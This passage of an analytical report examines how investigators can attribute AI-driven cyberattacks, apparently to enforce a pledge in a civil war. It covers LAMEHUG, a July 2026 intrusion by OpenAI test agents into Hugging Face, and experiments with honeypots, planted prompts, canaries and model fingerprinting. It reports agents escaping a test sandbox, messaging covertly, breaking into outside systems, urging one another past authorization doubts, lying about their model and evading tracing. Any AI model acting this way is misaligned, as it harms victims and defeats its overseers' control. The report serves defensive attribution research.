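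CERT-UA could establish this because it had the program. Ordinary malware contains the commands it will run, but LAMEHUG contained descriptions of commands and an address to send them to. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, an analysis for the security company Cato Networks, recovered these descriptions, which were in plain English under a simple encoding. The code also contained the model's name and about 270 access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. It sent its requests through Hugging Face to Hyperbolic, a company that rents out computing power. Either company could in principle have kept records, and the tokens would have identified the accounts.

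A single captured program was therefore enough to show that the attackers had used AI and which model they had requested, but it was much weaker evidence of who they were. CERT-UA linked the program with moderate confidence to APT28, the hacking group also known as Fancy Bear. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from CERT-UA's parent agency, repeated this and said that Russian special services control the group. But CERT-UA gave no reasons for the link, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025).

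Ukraine was at war with Russia, so Russia could dismiss the accusation as propaganda. The evidence about the model would have been harder to dismiss, because Simonovich published fingerprints of the captured files. Any researcher with a copy could confirm that it was the same program he had analyzed and read the model's name in it. The evidence on GTG-1002 was much richer, but only Anthropic could see all of it. A mediator would probably find it easier to rely on LAMEHUG's code, at least to determine which model the attackers requested.

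The attackers had also made little effort to hide the AI, which is one reason Simonovich thinks they were testing an idea. Qwen 2.5-Coder is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. If the attackers had run their own copy, the captured program might have contained only the address of an unfamiliar server. The commands left on a victim's computer would not have identified the model, because they were routine ones an administrator could have written.

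A model name in the code also shows only which model the program requested, and a different one may have responded. Anthropic found that GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminal group, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A faction that bought its AI from a similar reseller could use a forbidden model while believing it was using a permitted one.

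### What investigators can infer without the vendor

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* analysed PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends descriptions of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini and carries out the actions the model returns. As with LAMEHUG, the code names the model, so investigators who capture the code can tell which model it uses. This time the investigator was also the vendor, and Google disabled the assets linked to the operation. However, PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new access keys remotely, so closing one account would not necessarily cut it off from the model.

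An AI wrote parts of CANFAIL, a program that Google links to suspected Russian hackers, but the program does not call a model when it runs. Google's evidence is the comments that the AI left in the code. In some of them, the AI noted that particular blocks of code are unused, which a person trying to disguise a program would be unlikely to write down.

Google also found criminals preparing to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It had high confidence that an AI had helped them find and exploit the flaw, because their code was written like a textbook, with many teaching notes, and included a severity rating that the model had apparently made up. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini and did not name the model. The security company Volexity had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 about a group with suspected links to China. According to The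 Stack, Volexity cited the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and said that no single piece of evidence could be conclusive.

If a pledge permits some AI models, findings like these cannot show that anyone broke it. They may also become rarer, because malware authors could instruct a model to remove signs of AI writing from their code. Anthropic describes propagandists, including a Russian operative in the Central African Republic, who gave Claude that instruction for their articles.

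### Where a vendor's view ends

In the year to March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and human investigators had found breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Like Chess.com's count of closed accounts, this number does not show how many careful offenders remained. Vendors sometimes need outside help to find even a substantial operation. Anthropic, for example, began reviewing the Central African case after a tip from the research groups INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner.

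Hackers can also make a vendor's records misleading, for example by stealing a legitimate customer's keys to a model, so that the vendor sees the activity under that customer's name. Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys, which mixed the hacktivist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. If a mediator relied on account names alone, a thief could make an innocent party look like a violator.

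Some groups spread their work over many accounts and vendors. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that one China-linked group used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. Another tried a tool that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Each vendor would see only part of an operation, through short-lived accounts. Google suggests that vendors can look for network traces of these pooling services, but a vendor that found one would still have to work out who was behind it.

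An AI vendor may learn a lot about a user without learning whom the user works for. Anthropic traced GTG-10007, an operation it called espionage, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates and knew that one was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. The group collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but it concentrated its hands-on break-ins on targets inside China. Anthropic did not name a government that had ordered the operation. In a separate case, it traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

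The sophistication of an attack used to give investigators some clue to who was behind it, because only a few states could afford a large team of skilled hackers. Anthropic now says this clue is no longer reliable. In its 2026 cases, a lone hacktivist, a criminal gang and a state espionage group all ran campaigns that would previously have needed teams of operators.

### Whether a rival would believe the vendor

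Distrust of a vendor has the same effect as a high rate of false alarms. Suppose a vendor is as accurate as the test that falsely accused 1% of honest parties and was right in 90% of its accusations when a tenth of rivals cheated. Suppose also that a mediator thinks there is a 10% chance that the vendor would accuse the faction regardless of the evidence, perhaps because its home government wanted it to. The mediator should then expect an accusation to be right only 46% of the time, and would learn far less from the vendor's records, even if they were excellent.

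The victim can reduce this problem because it holds a separate record. If a vendor's logs show Claude sending a particular command at a particular second, and the victim's logs show the same command arriving a moment later, the vendor could not easily have invented the match. The vendor and the victim would have to compare logs, and researchers have begun to test how well such tracing works. Anthropic notified affected organisations in the GTG-1002 case, so some of them may have been able to do this privately. But a match would show only that Claude sent the command. Identifying the customer would still depend on the vendor's account records.

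Another company can sometimes provide a partial check. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had used Claude throughout its operations against Ukrainian and European governments. It published indicators this time and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. Microsoft had already described the part of the operation that targeted hotel guests in a July report. As Anthropic describes it, that report covers how the attackers stole data and delivered malware, so it is stronger evidence that the operation took place than that Claude ran it.

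A vendor is also more useful than most witnesses because it can respond to a violation immediately, by closing the account and cutting off the AI's help. This works only if the vendor finds the operation in time. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002's activity, and it saw signs that the group had given other teams its access to victims' systems, so those teams could continue spying without Claude.

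The government and the rebels in the civil war could try to build on this by agreeing to buy all their AI from vendors that both of them trust. Each vendor would then tell the mediator what the two commands had used it for. But a vendor can report only on its own service. The forbidden system may have escaped from its maker, so that no vendor is selling it, or it may be running on a foreign sponsor's servers, where the only company or state with records would be helping the cheat. If the rebels ran a copy on their own computers, there would be no outside records. They could send their translation work to an approved vendor and plan their offensives with the forbidden system, and the mediator would see only the translation work.

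## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an AI attack with an unknown owner

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company through which LAMEHUG had sent its requests. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI ran them on its own computers, so no vendor had a customer account to trace. OpenAI did not know that the agents had left the test, and it realised they were responsible eleven days after the first action that investigators later recovered.

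This case ended in an admission, unlike Niemann's game against Carlsen. Hugging Face published its conclusions five days before the AI's owner came forward, so anyone can compare what the company worked out alone with what had happened.

### From the first action to the admission

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the test environment isolated from the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

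Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the earliest to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing elsewhere and got into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. Over the weekend they ran commands on dozens of its servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

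Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published it the next day.

### How Hugging Face knew it was an AI

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion from end to end. It described thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived virtual computers called sandboxes. It also thought the attacker's software was built on a harness for security research, a program that passes tasks to a model and carries out the commands the model returns.

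The volume of activity is weak evidence that an AI carried out the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that peak at 7,677 actions on 11 July, or about one every eleven seconds. The average over the four and a half days was under three a minute. A few people working in shifts could keep up that pace, and an ordinary scanning program sends requests far faster. GTG-1002, by comparison, reached several operations per second.

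The variety of the actions is better evidence of an AI attacker than their number. Most of them failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and Hugging Face was struck by how quickly the agents replaced each failed approach with another. A simple script would have repeated the same attempts, and a person would probably have slowed down or given up on some of them.

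The agents also made mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described these in a post-mortem with contributions from nearly 700 heads of corporate security. iTnews' summary of it, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, reports that the agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of each other's work. They followed skilled moves with malformed, pointless commands and filled the logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. They also ran part of their operation through Hugging Face's own systems, which the Alliance considered too clumsy for any human to have chosen.

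The intruder's choice of targets was also odd. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face had evidence that most victims lack. While stopping the attack, it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer the agents had been using as a base, and it could then match the commands in those logs to its own server records. The agents had also left encryption keys behind, which helped investigators read much of what the agents had tried to hide. A government that found only the damage to its command network would have far less evidence.

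Hugging Face correctly said that the attacker was an AI before it could have known the answer. The Cloud Security Alliance published its list of signs on 27 July, after the owner had confessed, when signs of an AI are easier to find. Nobody has counted how often human intruders leave repeated actions and broken commands, so one correct call is little evidence of the rate of false alarms. Buggy scripts also repeat actions. The incoherent text is harder to explain without a language model, but a careful operator could filter it out. According to the post-mortem, later attacks may not show the same signs, because models will improve or experienced people will direct them.

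The logs were also less reliable than those left by a person or an ordinary program. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that the agents had polluted the evidence with monologues and with exercise code that looked like real rootkits, which are hidden tools for keeping control of a computer. Hugging Face's staff often could not tell the exercise code from real rootkits, and they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. A mediator would have to be just as cautious with an agent's notes. If an agent wrote that it was working for a particular army, that would be a reason to investigate the army, but the agent might have made it up.

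### Which model, and whose

The notice of 16 July described the model as "still not known". Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker had used a hosted model after getting round its safeguards, or an open-weight model that had none. Neither was right, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on its own models, and the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never meant to release. Hugging Face could not have identified that prototype by comparing the attack with every model on the market, and a pledge that relied on recognising known models would have the same weakness.

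Even OpenAI took weeks to give a full account of its models' role. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination" of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. A week later it described the unreleased model as an internal prototype. In late August its technical report attributed the intrusion to two models and described what each had done.

The two models had worked on the same intrusion. The prototype broke in first, and one GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the break-in on another server. A different GPT-5.6 Sol agent found a credential among the messages that agents left for each other and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. If a pledge had permitted GPT-5.6 Sol and forbidden the prototype, an inspector who examined only the access to those ten rows would have found a permitted model at work. The inspector would have missed that this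 model was using access other agents had obtained, and that the forbidden model had broken in first.

The owner turned out to be OpenAI. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July and asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its systems, which it did not connect with Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

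So Hugging Face held a clue that pointed to OpenAI, although OpenAI's account does not make clear whether anyone had noticed it before 20 July. The server name alone would have proved little, because an attacker could have planted it, or could have broken into OpenAI first and used its machines. The second explanation would have looked plausible, because the agents had attacked OpenAI's internal systems. The two companies settled the matter by comparing the stolen credentials, account and server name that each held and finding that they matched.

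As with GTG-1002, the victim and the company running the model each saw only one side of the attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate this problem. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have put the two sides together alone, and they managed it partly by luck, because OpenAI happened to ask about credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. Willison (2026) highlights this detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

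### What the victim could stop without knowing the owner

Hugging Face contained the attack a week before it learned whose AI agents had carried it out. Its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected a pattern in signals that looked minor on their own. Early probes had each fallen below the level at which staff would respond. According to Tom's Hardware, the company ended the intrusion two days after detecting it. It then closed the flaws and began replacing credentials, which it could do without knowing who was behind the attack.

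Hugging Face needed AI of its own to work that fast. It first sent the attack data to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. If a pledge allowed only AI from approved vendors, a faction's investigators might be blocked in the same way during an attack, unless the vendors had agreed to an exception beforehand.

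After the agents were shut out of Hugging Face, they went back to attacking OpenAI's own network and on 19 July gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the prototype. Only OpenAI, as the owner, could do that. Similarly, the government in the civil war described earlier could remove the forbidden system from its command network without learning who had sent it, but the rebels could still use the system to plan their next offensive.

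### If the owner had been a hostile state

OpenAI had practical reasons to come forward. It wanted Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, it was a Hugging Face customer, and Hugging Face already had the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Admitting responsibility also carried fairly little risk. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saying on the day of the admission that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Some legal risk remained, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, and the security writer Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI.

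A hostile state would have had none of those reasons. It would not have asked its victim to cancel stolen credentials, so the two investigations would never have been connected. Hugging Face would have known that an AI had attacked it, and perhaps why, since the agents kept looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym. That would have suggested that someone was testing a model on it. But the test was public, and a state could have faked an interest in it as cover.

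Police could still have followed the trail through the companies whose services the agents had used. Chocron and colleagues think that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases by combining company records, payment trails and legal orders, though each case takes a long time. Here the trail led first to two innocent people. The agents' storage account belonged to another company's customer, whose credentials had leaked onto the internet. The agents operated from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone. A hasty investigator might have accused either customer. Investigators would then have had to trace the connections back one more step, to computers in the hostile state, where a foreign legal order has no force. Even the tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose does not cover models that operators run themselves or vendors that collude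 with the attacker.

Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the agents had belonged to a Chinese company, and predicted an international crisis. He did not say how it would unfold, but the dates suggest one way. If American officials had accused the company on 17 July because of a server name in Hugging Face's records, it would have checked with its managers and sincerely denied the accusation, since they would have known no more than OpenAI's managers did that day. Washington would probably have thought the company was lying. If the company had found the evidence three days later, it would have had to choose between staying silent and admitting that its denial was false. A quick accusation would therefore have made an honest admission less likely.

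### How long operators took to find out

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to its technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of part of its internal software. It repaired the damage and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating with each other, or why that mattered.

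Other unauthorised AI actions in 2026 took months to come out. The table sets them beside OpenAI's two episodes.

| What happened | When it happened | When the operator learned | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | May | One team saw signs in late May | 5 August, in a public talk |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
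| Anthropic's models breach outside systems during tests | From April | By July | July |
| Unauthorised AI actions on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | August | September, when the government was told |
| Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies | May | By September | September |

The Hugging Face case became public within 12 days of the first recovered action, while the other cases that have come out took two to four months. Its victim was also unusually alert. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

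Delays of this length would matter in a war, because two months is enough for an offensive to succeed or fail and for a faction to become dependent on whatever helped it. An operator that watched its agents more closely could shorten the delay. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face intrusion as unsafe. But it had left them off to see what the models could do, and an army might remove them for the same reason.

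### Breaking a pledge without deciding to

These delays mean that a faction could break a pledge before any of its leaders knew. OpenAI describes the intrusion as something "no human directed", and the agents' success did not help the company, because they obtained partial answers to a different test. An investigator looking for someone who benefited from the attack would have found nobody. Many of the agents had already found the answer OpenAI's grader required, and continued because they wrongly expected the grader to also check how they had found it.

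The simplest case of this kind under a pledge against untrusted AI involves a laboratory that works for one side. The government's researchers might be testing a new model in isolation to learn whether they could trust it. If it escaped and attacked the rebels, the rebels would see an untrusted AI fighting for the government, even if the government had kept the model out of the war because of the pledge.

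A less obvious breach could begin when permitted agents accept help from a forbidden one. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. In one exchange, an agent noted that running code on Hugging Face's systems was probably unauthorised and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. In the civil war, rebel officers might order their permitted agents to find a weakness in the government's network. If the forbidden system had left useful instructions where those agents would come across them, the agents might follow them and report success. The officers would then have used an untrusted AI's help even though nobody had offered it to them.

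The pledge could make each side responsible for what its agents do, whether or not anyone ordered it. It could also require each side to keep its agents' records, check them regularly and report any breach it finds. A commander who kept no records would then have broken the pledge, and a mediator could prove that more easily than secret use of an AI. The rules would have to treat a promptly reported breach more leniently than one the other side discovered, or nobody would report breaches.

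Leniency for accidents gives a cheat an excuse. A rebel command that deliberately used the forbidden system could blame its agents, and the evidence of who gave the orders would be in the rebels' own records. OpenAI's claim that nobody directed its agents also rests on its own records, although outsiders have examined some of them. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the signs OpenAI missed in May and June.

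METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. An AI company might agree to that after an embarrassing accident, but a rebel command that did so would give its enemy the means to study the AI that reads its intercepts and drafts its orders.

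## Experiments on telling which AI is attacking, and for whom

Real intrusions, such as the one at Hugging Face, rarely show how often investigators are wrong. In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the attacker, so they can count the mistakes. Since 2024, several teams have run such experiments on the separate steps of proving a breach, from noticing that the attacker is an AI to naming the state behind it.

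### Spotting an AI among millions of visitors

In the earliest of these experiments, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) ran a decoy server on the open internet for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. This kind of decoy, called a honeypot, is deliberately easy to break into, so anyone who tries is probably a hacker. Theirs had ten internet addresses in different countries. Some had names that sounded sensitive, including one that suggested an Israeli defence agency, and search engines popular with hackers listed them.

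The server tested every visitor in two ways. First, its welcome text, files and replies contained instructions for a language model to do something extra before continuing its task. In one version, the model had to enter a command that included the name of the first American president. An ordinary hacking script cannot understand such instructions, but a person can, so the second test measured how quickly the visitor replied. The researchers' own AI agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary scripts also replied within 1.7 seconds, so speed alone could not identify an AI agent.

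In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. One visitor followed the planted message with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed it but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person playing along.

That is one detection per million attempts, so a false alarm rate of one in a million could have produced all eight. Nobody could check whether they were false alarms, because nobody knew who the visitors were. The count could also be too low. An AI that ignored the planted message would have looked like a script, and a hacker who typed commands on an AI's advice would have looked like any other person. The decoy mostly attracted attackers who scan the whole internet for weak machines. A state that wanted to break into one particular headquarters would have had no reason to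 visit.

AI agents have since become warier. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar planted message on agents that each ran one of five current models. The message asked each agent to report which model it was, and in 30 attacks none gave its real model name. The agents recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate them, and in 12 of the 21 attacks that the researchers could analyse, they also called the server a trap. One warned its operator that the server was collecting information on AI agents.

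Even so, the agents sent 27 replies to the address in the message, some blank and some with a false name. A script would not have replied, so planted text can still reveal that a language model is reading, although it may also reveal the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite another study in which an AI attacker recognised 19% of decoys without advice on spotting them and 97% with it. A government that planted such a message in its command network might therefore catch the rebels' AI agent only once, because the rebels would then know what to look for.

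### Recognising the model

The main experiment by Pasquini and colleagues uses a subtler test, named after a story in the Book of Judges in which guards identified fugitives by how they pronounced "shibboleth". The decoys offer the attacker something valuable, such as the passwords to a system for distributing software. To get it, an agent must fill in what looks like routine paperwork, giving the name of its model and writing short texts such as a maintenance log entry. The researchers then compare the writing with samples from known models.

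They tested 15 models on seven kinds of hacking task, mostly in three popular harnesses.

Agents gave false names in 32% of the attacks, although nobody had told them to. They usually gave the name of a retired model, and 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be the same old version of Claude. One agent running Grok 4.6 introduced itself 123 times under 69 different names and spellings. A mediator who took the names in an attacker's messages at face value would therefore often blame the wrong model. Pasquini and colleagues compiled a list of habitual false names and found that the first plausible name not on it was correct in 89% of attacks.

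The researchers identified the right model from writing alone in 45% of attacks on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% by guessing. Using the declared name when there was a valid one, and the writing otherwise, raised accuracy to 90–92%. Accuracy stayed in that range when the researchers withheld all their samples from one harness or one kind of task, although accuracy from writing alone fell to as low as 36%.

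The researchers also instructed six of the models to use a particular false name. The agents complied in 92% of attacks, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing fell only from 81% to 77%. This test covered one task and only six models, which may be why identification by writing did better than in the main experiment. All the false names belonged to models that the researchers had no samples of. They did not test an agent that claimed to be one of the other known models, which is what someone trying to frame a rival would want.

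How well a test with 90% accuracy could enforce a pledge depends on which models it confuses. Suppose the forbidden system is one of the 15 models, a tenth of rivals cheat, and the test's mistakes are spread evenly over the other 14 models. The test would mistake a permitted model for the forbidden one only about once in 140 cases, and 93% of its accusations would be right. At the 45% accuracy achieved from writing alone, only 56% would be right. But the mistakes are not spread evenly. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes gave the name of its sibling, GLM-5.3. If half the mistakes about a permitted model pointed to a forbidden sibling, only 67% of accusations would be right even at 90% accuracy. A pledge that forbids one version of a model and permits another would therefore be especially hard to enforce.

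Comparing writing also requires samples of the forbidden system, because the test always picks the closest match among the models it has samples from. If nobody outside the rebel command has seen the system, the test will pick some other model. Asking the agent to name its model avoids this problem if the agent answers honestly. In a small trial on the open internet, one decoy reported a model and a harness that were both missing from the researchers' set. An untrusted AI trying to stay hidden would be less likely to answer honestly.

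Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tested how well a method for identifying models by their habits works when some models are unfamiliar. They gave 24 models coding tasks that reveal habits, such as whether an agent checks its own work and what it does when the instructions conflict with the tests. When the method had samples of every candidate, it named the right model 91% to 99% of the time. When they added unfamiliar models related to the known ones, balanced accuracy, which weighs errors on familiar and unfamiliar models equally, was about 80%.

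The checker sets the tasks in that experiment, so the method would suit an inspector whom the rebels allowed to examine their AI. It would also suit a customer who suspects that a reseller has swapped models, as the criminal group that sold cheap access to Claude did. The victim of an attack cannot set tasks for its attacker in the same way.

### When the model has been modified

A cheating rival could alter a forbidden model and then deny that it is the same one. Pasquini and colleagues did not test modified models, but other laboratory results suggest that whether an altered model can still be identified depends on how it was altered.

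Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper computers. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) reports an attempt to tell whether a text was written by a model at its usual precision or by one of two compressed versions of that model. The method was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Compression seems to change a model's writing very little, so a compressed copy of a forbidden system should still write much like the original.

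A model's maker can also prepare for theft by training the model to answer certain questions in a secret pattern. According to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), one such pattern survived compression almost intact. This would help in the civil war only if the company that lost the forbidden system had planted a pattern beforehand and someone could ask the suspected copy those questions.

A model that has learned from another model's answers, a process called distillation, is harder to recognise. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports nearly perfect results at identifying which model another had learned from, but in controlled tests. Outside the laboratory, many models may have learned from one another, and their true ancestry is often unclear. Imitation also makes models harder to tell apart. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026)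 describes an experiment in which a judge had to say which of two models had written an answer. The judge's advantage over guessing was already small, at 0.158, and fell to 0.081 after one model had trained on the other's answers. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing that a vendor can tune a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A forbidden model might pass for a permitted one in this way, or an innocent party's model might look like the forbidden one.

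Inspectors can learn more if they can look inside both models. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a method called REEF, which feeds the same inputs to two models and compares their internal activity. It can determine whether one model was made from the other by further training, compression or removing parts. But the rebels would have to open their model to the mediator, and the government would need a copy of the forbidden system for comparison. A defender who has only the traces of an attack has access to neither model.

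### Finding the account behind an agent

Chocron and colleagues propose linking the vendor's records to the victim's using a "canary", a distinctive signal that the victim's side places where the agent will read it.

In the civil war, the mediator could run the procedure. Suppose an AI agent is searching the government's network. The mediator puts a file containing an unusual reference code where the agent is likely to find it, and notes when the agent opens it. The agent sends what it reads to its model, so the code ends up in the records of the model's vendor. The mediator then asks every vendor to search its records from around that time for the code. A vendor that finds the code knows which account the agent was using, and can suspend the account or pass the customer's details to the mediator under whatever legal process applies. The mediator never sees other customers' records.

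This works very well against an operator who is not trying to hide. In the experiments, the search found every code that reached the records. The main difficulty is that many agents shorten or summarise what they read before passing it to the model, which can remove the code. Codes in the visible text of web pages survived best. The eight most durable types reached the model more than 60% of the time even when another AI had first extracted the page's contents.

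An operator trying to hide can remove such codes, so Chocron and colleagues also tested signals that lie in the meaning of the material, such as a caller's mood or a web page's subject and layout. Each signal is common by itself, so the mediator secretly draws several from a long list and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table shows results with five signals, for agents that browsed the web, held conversations or attacked practice websites.

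| Agent's task | Signals needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Innocent sessions matched | Found if the operator hides without knowing the list | Found if the operator knows the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The false matches would be a serious problem for a large vendor. If 10,000 customer sessions were active during the search period, the hacking test would match about 360 innocent ones along with the guilty one. With a stricter setting of nine signals, of which six had to match, the conversation test wrongly matched only 0.2% of innocent sessions, or about 20 in 10,000, but it found only 79% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for the vendor's staff to investigate.

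The mediator could also mark the same agent again with a fresh set of signals. If the errors were independent, a second hacking test would reduce the 360 innocent sessions to about 13, and a third would probably clear them all. In practice, some innocent sessions would keep matching because they resemble the marked one, and the agent might finish its work before the third test. A random code avoids these false matches because it would almost never appear in an innocent session by chance.

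Agents could evade a match, as the last column shows, but trying to do so made them worse at their work. In separate runs with more signals, the share of exercises that hacking agents solved fell from 39% to 17% in one comparison and from 31% to 9% in another when they tried to hide. An operator who knew everything except the mediator's secret choice could avoid a match, but the agent then lost between 43% and 84% of the innocent material it would otherwise have used. A spy who needs one document might accept these losses, but they would matter more to a rebel command that depended on its agents every day.

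No vendor appears to have tried the procedure on its real records. The conversations were synthetic, the hacking agent was a small model attempting 15 exercises, and the false match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to find.

The design also assumes that the vendor hosts the model, keeps records and answers honestly. The mediator could test a vendor's honesty by opening accounts in secret, planting codes in them, and checking whether the vendor reports them. But a vendor could pass every such test and still lie about one important customer.

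A mediator might learn something from planted signals even when no vendor finds them. The rebels' AI translates intercepted radio traffic, so the government could broadcast a distinctive phrase that the rebels are likely to intercept. If the pledge requires both sides to use approved vendors and none of them finds the phrase, the rebels may be translating their intercepts somewhere else. They may also have missed the broadcast or given it to a human translator, so the mediator would have reason to ask questions but not proof of a breach.

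### One AI, five impersonations

Even if investigators find the right account, it may belong to a front company or to a customer whose keys were stolen. To link an operation to a state, they therefore also look at which tools the hackers prefer, which weaknesses they exploit and what they do once inside. The ATT&CK catalogue, published by the American non-profit MITRE, lists the known techniques of more than 140 hacking groups.

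Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested whether an AI could imitate those habits. They gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, instructions based on the catalogue's description of a group and told it to attack a simulated network. It played three Russian groups (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one Chinese group (APT41) and one North Korean group (the Lazarus Group). As each group, it attacked an enterprise network and a military one, and faced two different AI defenders on each, for a total of 20 runs. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before each attack.

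The attacker broke into the enterprise network in all ten runs and took over 2 to 12 machines. On the military network, which was divided into well-separated parts, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The attacker on this network rarely got beyond the first steps, which are much the same for every hacker.

For the ten successful attacks, Balassone and colleagues checked what share of the AI's techniques appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group it was imitating. The share was 80% for APT29 (33 of 41 techniques), 71% for APT28, 64% for APT41, 60% for APT44 and 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38). They conclude that a state could run an AI with another nation's profile and be "plausibly mistaken" for that nation, and that individuals could now do the same.

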